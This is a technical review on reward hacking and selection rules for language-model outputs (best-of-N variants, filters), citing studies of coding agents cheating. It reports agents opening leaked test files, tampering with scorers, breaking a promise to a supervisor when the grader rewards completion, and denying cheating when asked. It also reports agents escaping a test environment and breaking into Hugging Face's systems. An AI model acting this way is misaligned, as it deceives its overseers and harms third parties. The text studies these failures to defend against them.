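Training an agent on a score can make an accidental flaw common, even when nothing suggests the agent is aiming for it. Sun and colleagues trained a coding agent using a model that predicts test results as the reward. One version of the model predicted the results without first reasoning about the code. After about 20 training steps, the agent's runs became much shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid fixes that the model accepted. With a version that reasoned first, the reward rose steadily and the runs shortened only gently. In a separate comparison, reasoning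 raised the accuracy of the predictions from 58% to 71%.

A good scorer rewards what the developer wants, so an agent's output alone often can't show whether the agent is aiming for a high score or for what the developer wants. Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse.

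In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, but then could finish its task only by editing it. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In both cases, the leaders supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the model's behaviour followed the grader. This is strong evidence that the model was aiming at the score, though it covers only one checkpoint in one kind of situation.

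Agents sometimes go well beyond the test files. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Choosing among the runs after they finished could not have undone the intrusion, because it had already happened.

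Deliberate exploits do the most damage on hard tasks. If the tests accept both honest solutions and cheating runs, the chance that repeated sampling returns an honest solution is at most the honest share of accepted runs. That share is 92% on an easy task where 60% of runs solve it honestly and 5% pass by cheating, but only 25% on a hard task where those figures are 5% and 15%.

### How often agents game their tests

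*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured one form of cheating without relying on a judge. It added a folder to each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks containing that task's solution and tests, as if they had been leaked by accident. Software in the environment recorded every time an agent opened the planted files. The table shows how often five agents did so at least once, depending on the warning in their instructions.

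| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacks" | Hint of a leak | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because developers can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes they don't know about. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase might be chance because each task had only one run.

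These rates are lower bounds on cheating of all kinds, since the software detects only access to the planted files. The first column is harder to interpret because some agents may have opened the files during ordinary exploration. The paper says a note in the folder tells agents to stay out, but the note as printed only explains what the files are for. In one run where the files were opened, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

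Agents opened the files more often on tasks that took longer to solve, which fits the concern about hard tasks. Half of the first violations came in the first quarter of the run. An agent that copies the reference solution also submits correct code, so tests and scorers that check only the final change can't detect the violation, though a scorer that checks the trajectory could.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the kind of temptation. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Best-of-N with those tests would return a cheating run whenever the samples included one. In EvilGenie, the same models cheated in at most 2% of cases. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench,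 so no single figure describes how prone a model is to cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a broader comparison published in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

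Other tests give figures between these extremes. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models from an earlier generation. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Opportunities to cheat are also common. In an audit described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models instructed to look for shortcuts found ways to cheat the scoring of 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks.

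Developers can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models tested would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' reasoning also missed some cases. Judges that examine the work itself do better when the violation is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little.

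Better training can lower the rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements, although the flags also cover misbehaviour other than test-gaming.

Selection can multiply these rates, as it does with any rare mistake that scores well. If a scorer ranks cheating runs above honest ones and an agent cheats equally often on every task, best-of-32 raises a cheating rate of 0.8% to 23% and a rate of 4.1% to 74%. The totals are lower if the cheating is concentrated in a few situations. For example, an agent could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of its runs in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. Best-of-32 would then return a cheating run almost every time in that scenario, or 4%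 of the time overall. A developer therefore needs a separate rate for each type of task.

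## Selection rules that rely less on the score

In best-of-N sampling, N determines both how many candidates the system considers and how strongly the score decides among them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes best-of-N's weakness at large N to this combination. Drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to find a rare good answer, but also exposes it more to scoring errors. Other rules keep the same generator and reward model but add a separate setting for how strongly the score decides, so the system can draw many candidates without always returning the highest-scoring one.

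The flawed verifier from the earlier example can serve as a test case. About a quarter of its candidates score 0.9, of which 60% are correct; a quarter score 0.5, of which 40% are correct; and half score 0.1, of which 10% are correct. The 1% that exploit the verifier's flaw score 0.99 despite being wrong, so best-of-N accuracy peaks at 53% and then falls towards zero as N grows.

### Soft best-of-N

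Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The probability of picking candidate i, which has score r_i, is

exp(β·r_i) / (exp(β·r_1) + … + exp(β·r_N)).

If β is 0, the rule picks a candidate uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches best-of-N. With β = 10 in the example, a candidate that scores 0.99 is only 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.9, but a candidate that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. With very many candidates, accuracy settles at 54% instead of falling to zero.

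Aminian and colleagues analyse the rule after converting each score to its percentile among the generator's answers to the same question. They prove that the KL divergence from the generator is at most

log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))),

which approaches β as N grows. The same calculation shows that no output can become more than e^β times as likely as before. With β = 3 the limit is 20 times, so a mistake found in one answer in 1,000 could appear in at most 2% of outputs. Best-of-1,000 could return it 63% of the time.

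They also bound the shortfall in true reward compared with always returning one of the best answers:

shortfall ≤ √ε_β · (√C_score + √C_true) + 2·√(½ · log(1 + (C_score − 1)/N)) + log(C_true)/β.

C_true is one divided by the generator's chance of producing a truly best answer, and C_score is one divided by its chance of producing a highest-scoring answer. ε_β is an average of the squared scoring error that gives large errors more weight as β grows. The three terms account for the losses from scoring errors, from having only N candidates, and from sometimes passing over the top score. For best-of-N the last term disappears, but ε_β becomes the largest squared error on any answer. Smoothing can therefore give a better bound than best-of-N when a few errors are far larger than the rest, but best-of-N has the better bound when the scores contain no errors.

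A better bound doesn't guarantee better results, and these bounds are loose. If the generator produces the best answer 1% of the time and the highest-scoring answer 1% of the time, the first term is 20·√ε_β, which exceeds the largest possible shortfall of 1 when √ε_β is above 0.05.

Aminian and colleagues tested smoothing with a 1-billion-parameter generator on prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, using a language-model judge's harmlessness rating as the true reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small, since the ratings stayed at roughly 0.48 to 0.52 on a normalised scale. Ratings rose much higher with a strong reward model, so improving the reward model mattered more than smoothing the selection rule.

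Soft best-of-N needs no extra model, but unlike best-of-N, it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, and β = 100 would reduce accuracy in the example to 0.2%.

### Tuning the rule on labelled examples

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, chooses N or β using candidates with known true reward. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

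1. Collect candidates that have both a reward model score and a true reward. The true reward can come from checked answers or from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use.
2. Replace each score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1, and record the average true reward Q(u) at each percentile.
3. Use the known density of the winner's percentile, N·u^(N−1), to express the system's average true reward as a function of N.
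4. Find the N at which this average stops changing, by solving ∫₀¹ Q(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0, and round it to a whole number.

The factor 1 + N·ln u is positive above a certain percentile (about the 90th for N = 10) and negative below it. At the solution, the true reward gained by adding probability above that percentile equals the true reward lost by removing probability below it.

If the true reward equals the score percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above that, the equation gives N = 3.9, which rounds to 4. The average true reward is 0.62 at N = 4 and would be 0.07 at N = 50. To tune soft best-of-N, the method fixes N and searches for the β at which true reward and score percentile are uncorrelated among the selected outputs.

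A solution of the equation can also be the lowest point of the curve. In the earlier example where accuracy rises, falls and then rises again, the equation has two solutions, and a standard root-finder could return the low point instead of the peak. Computing the average for every N from the same data avoids this problem.

The labels also have to include enough candidates with very high scores. HedgeTune returns one setting for all questions, although the turning point can differ between questions.

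Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging with small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on preference labels from a larger reward model, AlpacaRM. In some runs they made a quarter of these labels unreliable. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning β found the peak. When relying on the small model's scores always lowered the true reward, the best β was 0, which amounts to ignoring the scores. AlpacaRM also served as the true reward, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred the answers.

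The same paper introduces best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of draws. When scores are percentiles, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches as the number of candidates grows.

### Limiting how far selection can move

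Huang and colleagues use a different measure to limit how far selection moves from the generator. Each output has a ratio of its probability under the selection rule to its probability under the generator, and C is the average of this ratio over the outputs that the rule selects. They call C coverage, but it is a different quantity from pass@N. If a rule returned only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator, C would be one divided by the generator's accuracy. For a question that the generator solves 2% of the time, C would be 50. The chi-squared divergence of the rule from the generator is (C − 1)/2.

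A small C limits the damage from scoring errors, wherever they occur. If ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary candidates, the average size of the error on selected outputs is at most √(C·ε²). With ε² = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a rule with C = 4 has an average error of at most 0.2. For best-of-100, C is about 50, so the limit is 0.71.

Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, maximises the average score minus γ times the chi-squared divergence. The solution multiplies the generator's probability of each output y by

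max(0, (r(y) − t)/γ),

where the cut-off t makes these weights average 1. Outputs that score below t never appear, and above t the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. With γ = 0.1 in the example, t is about 0.52. Candidates that score 0.9 become 3.8 times as likely as before and those that exploit the flaw become 4.7 times as likely, which gives an accuracy of 57%.

To apply the rule, the system draws N candidates and computes t from their scores. It then goes through the candidates in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

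Huang and colleagues prove that no rule restricted to sampling, scoring and reading the generator's probabilities can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼·√(C·ε²), where C is now the value for the ideal policy used for comparison. With the right γ, their rule matches this limit up to a constant factor. The worst-case shortfall of best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal N. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.001, the shortfall is around 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for their rule.

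They also prove that for any γ, once N is large enough, a fixed bound on the shortfall holds no matter how many more samples are drawn. Performance can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than the bound. The ideal γ depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

The next table compares best-of-8,192 with the chi-squared rule at its best γ. It shows each method's percentage lift in accuracy over a random answer from the generator, Phi-3-Mini. The MMLU results cover only the mathematics and chemistry parts of that set of exam questions.

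| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: chi-squared | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: chi-squared | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The chi-squared rule removes most of the harm done by OASST but gives no benefit with Llama-RM. Many of the differences are not statistically significant, and the comparison favours the chi-squared rule because Huang and colleagues tuned γ but not N. They expected a modest benefit on these tasks because, under their theory, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

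Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether true reward is the right measure of success on open-ended tasks. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the numerical size of a "true reward" may mean little. They instead measure success by win rate, the chance that the returned answer is better than a random one from the generator, and scorer error by how often the scorer misorders two ordinary answers. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared rule, even with the best tuning, can be worse than their own alternative by an arbitrarily large factor.

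Their alternative is much simpler. The system draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M scores. With M = 4 it picks from the top quarter, and accuracy in the example is 58%. Only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-N. As N grows, no output becomes more than M times as likely as before. Ignoring constants, the shortfall in win rate is at most

E_M + M·ε + 1/N,

where ε is the scorer's misordering rate and E_M measures how much of the ideal policy lies beyond the reach of a rule that can make outputs at most M times as likely. The guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but it quickly becomes empty as M does. A scorer that misorders 2% of pairs contributes 0.16 at M = 8 and 2 at M = 100, which is more than the largest possible shortfall.

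Drawing more samples does no harm under this rule because extra samples soon stop changing the result. With M = 8 and a perfect scorer, the win rate levels off at about 94%, compared with 89% for best-of-8. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where nobody needs a guarantee for large N.

All three limits fail if the setting is too permissive, as the example shows when the number of candidates is very large.

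| Rule | Suitable setting | Accuracy | Permissive setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | β = 10 | 54% | β = 100 | 0.2% |
| Chi-squared penalty | γ = 0.1 | 57% | γ = 0.001 | 6% |
| Random choice from the top scores | Top quarter | 58% | Top 1% | 0% |

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A reward model's errors are often largest on text unlike its training data. Yu and colleagues, who measured a clear decline for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K, subtract a penalty from each candidate's score based on how unfamiliar the candidate looks. Their method, called caution, is the reverse of curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

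The method adds a small predictor network to the reward model. When the reward model reads an answer, its intermediate layers produce long lists of numbers that represent the text. The predictor learns to reproduce the numbers from one of these layers, using the generator's ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. It needs no information about which answers are correct. On familiar kinds of text its predictions are close, and on unfamiliar text they tend to be further off. The adjusted score is

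r(y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

The system then returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. The penalty takes about as much compute as the original score, and the system can calculate both in parallel.

The table gives accuracy at N = 512 with the OASST reward model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K questions, so the other two columns show how well it generalizes.

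| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 percentage points at the same N. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative increase from the reward model's result at N = 512 to the combined method's peak of 82.6%. The combined method also declined slightly from that peak.

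On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model's score to the penalty made selection worse than using the penalty alone, and on BIG-Bench Hard it halved the accuracy. Even on GSM8K, adding the score gained less than one point over the penalty alone. OASST was evidently poor at selecting among 512 candidates, and these results are much better evidence that caution can limit the harm from a bad reward model than that it can improve selection with a good one.

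Part of the gain may come from choosing typical answers, which tend to follow the required format. A majority vote also favours typical answers, but the main results don't include a comparison with one.

In one of the paper's ablations, replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network left accuracy on GSM8K at 74.9% or lower, so the penalty needs features that capture something about the task. In another, the larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones, but final accuracy was lower (78.4–80.2%, compared with 81.3–82.2%). A predictor that also reproduces the features of unfamiliar text can't flag that text.

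Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with linear rewards, caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with √(log N). They describe their assumptions as somewhat strong.

### Are limits on the distribution too conservative?

Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared rule overly conservative because it restricts every departure from the generator's usual outputs, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong there. The disagreement is partly within one group of researchers, since Adam Block co-wrote the papers on the chi-squared rule, the top-scores rule and caution.

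The criticism is partly justified. A limit that stops rare mistakes from becoming more than ten times as likely also stops rare correct answers from becoming more than ten times as likely. If the generator solves a question 1% of the time, such a rule can't exceed 10% accuracy even with a perfect scorer, while best-of-100 would reach 63%. In Huang and colleagues' table, the chi-squared rule brings no improvement with a reward model that was already working well.

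But a penalty on each candidate helps only if it is larger for the candidates that the scorer gets wrong. If the answers that exploit the flaw in the example look unfamiliar enough, the penalty moves them below the others and accuracy returns to 60%. If they look ordinary, the penalty does nothing and accuracy falls to zero as N grows. The limits give 54–58% in both cases.

The penalty can miss an exploit because the predictor learns from the generator's own answers. If the generator already has a habit that the reward model overrates, such as claiming to have checked its work, that habit is in the predictor's training data and isn't penalized. This is a particular concern for generators trained against a similar reward model. A correct solution that uses an unusual method may also be penalized as if it were an exploit.

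Published results don't show which approach is better in practice, because Yu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the chi-squared rule and the two papers' experiments use different generators. The approaches can also be combined. Choosing at random from the top quarter of penalised scores would give about 60% in the example if the penalty catches the exploit and 58% if it doesn't.

### Weighting several models by reliability

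A developer with some labelled examples can also use them to decide how much weight to give each scorer. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool"), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) apply the soft best-of-N formula to a weighted sum of several models' scores. The scores can come from reward models or from language models, whose score is the log-probability they assign to the answer. An algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to maximise the average true reward of the selected candidates on the labelled prompts, and the weights then stay fixed.

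In a test on multiple-choice science questions, the researchers paired an image-reading model that was right 63.4% of the time with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its fitted weight became negative, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer. A version that allowed no negative weights and kept the generator's weight fixed, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, gave such a scorer a weight of zero. The negative weight worked because the scorer's errors were equally common in the labelled examples and the test. If a developer replaced the bad scorer with a good one and kept the old weight, the system would favour wrong answers.

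One experiment on GSM8K combined the scores of four small language models, with weights fitted on 200 labelled problems. The weighted combination usually selected better answers than any single model's score or the plain sum. With Gemma-3-1B as the generator, about 73% of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, by far the strongest of the four, and most of the rest to Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy stayed below 80% in that test, while a single answer from Phi-3.5-mini was right 81.5% of the time, so a developer who could run Phi-3.5-mini would do better to use it as the generator. When Phi-3.5-mini was the generator, the accuracies of all the selection methods were within a few points of each other.

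### Planning the budget from a labelled pilot

Iyengar proposes SPLIT, a planner that decides how to allocate a computing budget, including how much to rely on the verifier. The developer first runs a pilot, sampling a few dozen answers per task and labeling them. From this pilot, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, and how strongly errors are correlated across generators and across repeated verifier calls. It then uses the accept/reject formula, averaged over tasks, to predict the success of each combination of generator, sample count and verification that fits the budget, and selects the best one.

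Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives the loss in percentage points compared with the best choice in hindsight.

| Setting | SPLIT | A fixed rule that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest generator: 12.35 |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | Nine judge calls per candidate: 3.84 |
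| SWE-bench Verified, coding agent | 0.33 | Accept only scores of at least 0.5: 2.62 |

Across all settings, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best allocation, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The rule "always use the strongest generator" failed on MATH because even one answer from that generator exceeded the small budgets. For the coding agent, SPLIT did not use the verifier when there was only one run, set a lenient threshold for two runs, and set a stricter one for four or more.

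The range of 0.02 to 0.8 depends on using a suitable version of SPLIT in each setting. On the coding tasks, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task lost 2.36 points. Choosing between the versions automatically lost 0.56 points.

SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which one looks best. On MATH, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the loss from the resulting choices averaged 0.54. The pilot has to resemble the tasks that follow and use the same generators.

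### Where no true labels exist

These rules differ in whether they need true labels to run at all or only to choose a good setting.

| Rule | Use of true labels | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | To choose β | Runs, but β may be too strict or too permissive |
| HedgeTune | To find the peak | Can't run without a substitute |
| Chi-squared penalty | To choose γ | Runs, and the floor holds, but it may be very low |
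| Random choice from the top scores | To choose M | Runs, and no output becomes more than M times as likely as N grows |
| Caution | To choose λ | Runs, because the predictor needs only unlabelled answers |
| SLOP | To fit the weights | Can't run without a substitute |
| SPLIT | To label the pilot | Can't run without a substitute |

Caution depends least on labels. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 stayed between 79.8% and 81.0% as the penalty's share of the total score rose from 60% to 100%, so a rough guess at the share would have been enough. At a share of 20%, accuracy was only 72.5%. The best share is presumably smaller when the reward model is good, but a developer without labels doesn't know how good the reward model is.

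Where checked answers don't exist, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, or preference data with an ordinary search over settings. Tuning then maximises whatever the substitute measures. If a judge in the example also accepted the answers that exploit the flaw, accuracy measured by its verdicts would rise towards 100% with more samples, and HedgeTune would select the largest N available. A judge's labels are therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward model's, and checking this requires at least a few trustworthy labels.

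A developer with no labels can still choose M based on how much harm they will accept. With M = 10, a mistake that occurs in one candidate in 10,000 can appear in at most about one output in 1,000, no matter how flawed the reward model is or how many candidates the system draws.

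## Safety filters combined with reward ranking

Limiting selection does not distinguish unsafe answers from other mistakes. Some systems handle safety separately, with a second learned model called a safety filter. Such a system draws N candidates, discards those whose safety score is below a threshold, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest reward score. If the filter rejects every candidate, the system declines to answer.

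The filter is meant to remove unsafe answers, and the reward model then picks a good one from the rest. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) considers a related method, which subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward. It argues that drawing more samples will eventually find the best response if the generator can produce it and both models are accurate. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) drops the assumption that the models are accurate. It uses the term safety hacking for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

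### The argument, premise by premise

The worry that drawing more samples can make a filtered system less safe rests on five claims, only one of which is a theorem.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The filter accepts some unsafe answers | Empirical, with strong support |
| The system returns the accepted answer with the highest reward | True by design |
| Among accepted answers, the very highest rewards go almost entirely to unsafe ones | Empirical, and dependent on the reward model and the question |
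| If so, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100% as N grows | Theorem, for independent samples |
| The chance rises noticeably at values of N that developers can afford | Empirical, with a measured rise of a few percentage points |

Hu (2026) tested four open safety filters in *Safety-Flag*, using roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of ShieldGemma's misses were outside its intended scope, because its policy covers only four types of harm, but users' requests won't be limited to those four types. If 3% of a generator's answers are unsafe and the filter misses 34.5% of those, about 1% of all answers are unsafe and accepted.

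### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues split the problem into two stages. Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the further increase in unsafe selections from ranking the accepted answers by reward.

For a given question, pick any reward level t. Let a be the chance that a single sample is safe, accepted and scores above t, and let u be the chance that it is unsafe, accepted and scores above t. If the N samples include at least one of the second kind and none of the first, the system returns an unsafe answer. Therefore

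P(unsafe) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

If no safe accepted answer scores above t, then a = 0 and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − u)^N. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, are accepted and score higher than every safe one. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

A matching upper bound can show that an unsafe selection is unlikely. The system returns a safe answer if at least one safe accepted sample scores above t and no unsafe accepted sample does. Suppose one sample in ten is safe, accepted and above t, while only one in 100,000 is unsafe, accepted and above t. At N = 100, the chance of an unsafe selection is then at most about 0.1%.

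In the theorem about large N, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 100% if the level t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe samples above it, N·a, shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·u, grows without limit. Unsafe answers then have the heavier score tail. As with wrong answers, normally distributed errors with a wider spread for unsafe answers are enough to cause this.

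Best-of-N can return unsafe outputs even when the filter and reward model have small average errors. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a generator that has only two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe, where the unsafe one appears with a small probability ε. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. With ε = 0.0001 and a filter threshold of 0.95, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.0095, and the reward model's can be arbitrarily small. Yet best-of-N returns the unsafe output whenever it is among the samples, and at N = 30,000 there is a 95% chance that it is.

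In the example, the N at which unsafe selection becomes likely is proportional to 1/ε, so a filter that lets through a hundredth as many unsafe answers allows a hundred times as many samples at the same risk. This better filter may be enough protection for a developer who never draws more than 100 samples, even though it does not change the limit for infinite N.

The theorem applies to one question at a time. If the heavier unsafe tail occurs on 10% of questions, the overall rate of unsafe selections eventually reaches at least 10%, but it needn't approach 100%.

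The proofs also require independent samples from a fixed distribution, so they don't cover beam search, Monte Carlo tree search, or agents that revise their work after reading a score. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such procedures could amplify a filter's errors more strongly, because each round steers generation towards high scores, but they haven't proved or measured this.

### A simulation

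Wachi and colleagues first tested the mechanism on simulated candidates. Each candidate has a 39% chance of being safe and accepted, a 1% chance of being unsafe but accepted, and a 60% chance of being rejected. The true reward is 0.8 for a safe candidate and 0.2 for an unsafe accepted one. The reward model adds a normally distributed error to the true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

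The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. At N = 8,192, about 3,200 of the accepted answers were safe and only about 80 were unsafe, but the highest score was about 2.6 among the unsafe answers and about 1.5 among the safe ones.

Picking at random among the accepted answers kept the rate of unsafe answers near its starting value at every N, so the increase comes from the ranking. The increase also depends on the spread of the reward model's errors. When the errors for unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate at N = 8,192 was 69.7%. When the standard deviation was 0.2, the same as for safe answers, the rate fell to zero by N = 32 because the reward model then ranked the safe answers first.

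### The experiment with language models

In the main experiment, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The filter, Llama Guard 3, accepted responses with a safety score of at least 0.95. The reward model was Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model from Peking University. The researchers counted a response as unsafe if a separate classifier, built for the HarmBench test of harmful behaviour, labelled it that way.

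They then repeated the ranking with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, using the same responses and filter decisions. In a third test, they used Beaver again and replaced the filter with a small version of ShieldGemma. The table gives the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe. The last two columns split the N = 256 figure by whether the filter had also accepted a safe answer to the same prompt.

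| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe answer accepted | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With a single sample, any unsafe answer that passes the filter is returned because there is no alternative. With 256 samples, the filter had almost always accepted a safe answer too, but Beaver ranked an unsafe answer above all the safe ones so often that the total number of unsafe answers returned still rose. Skywork did this less than half as often, and its total fell.

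The difference between Beaver and Skywork is the strongest result, because only the ranking changed. With one selection per prompt at N = 256, the 13.4% rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the 6.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.7-point rise with ShieldGemma is less certain, because the two rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points.

These percentages leave out prompts on which the system declined to answer. With ShieldGemma, the share of such prompts fell from 14.2% at N = 1 to 1.3% at N = 256. The system returned an unsafe answer on about 10.4% of all prompts at N = 1 and 14.6% at N = 256, so users would see a larger increase than the one in the table.

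The experiment's prompts were chosen to elicit harm, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. The HarmBench classifier is also a learned model, and ranking by reward could favour safe answers that the classifier wrongly labels unsafe. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because GPT-5 mini, which rated each answer on safety and usefulness together, also gave lower ratings to the answers selected with Beaver as N grew. The rise to 13.4% is far from the near-certainty in the simulation, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that unsafe answers would eventually be selected on most prompts.

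The difference probably comes from how the two reward models were trained. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained the reward model only on the helpfulness rankings. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that complies ranks higher on helpfulness than a refusal, and a separate cost model has to account for the harm. Training a reward model this way does little to make it score harmful answers lower.

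*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a reward model on general preferences, and the model already separates safe answers from unsafe ones well. The paper reports 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and 82.8% on a set of harmlessness comparisons designed for best-of-N. Pairing a helpfulness-only reward model with a safety filter therefore gives up a second safety check, because the ranking can't catch what the filter misses. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since only two reward models were tested.

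### Constrained pessimistic sampling

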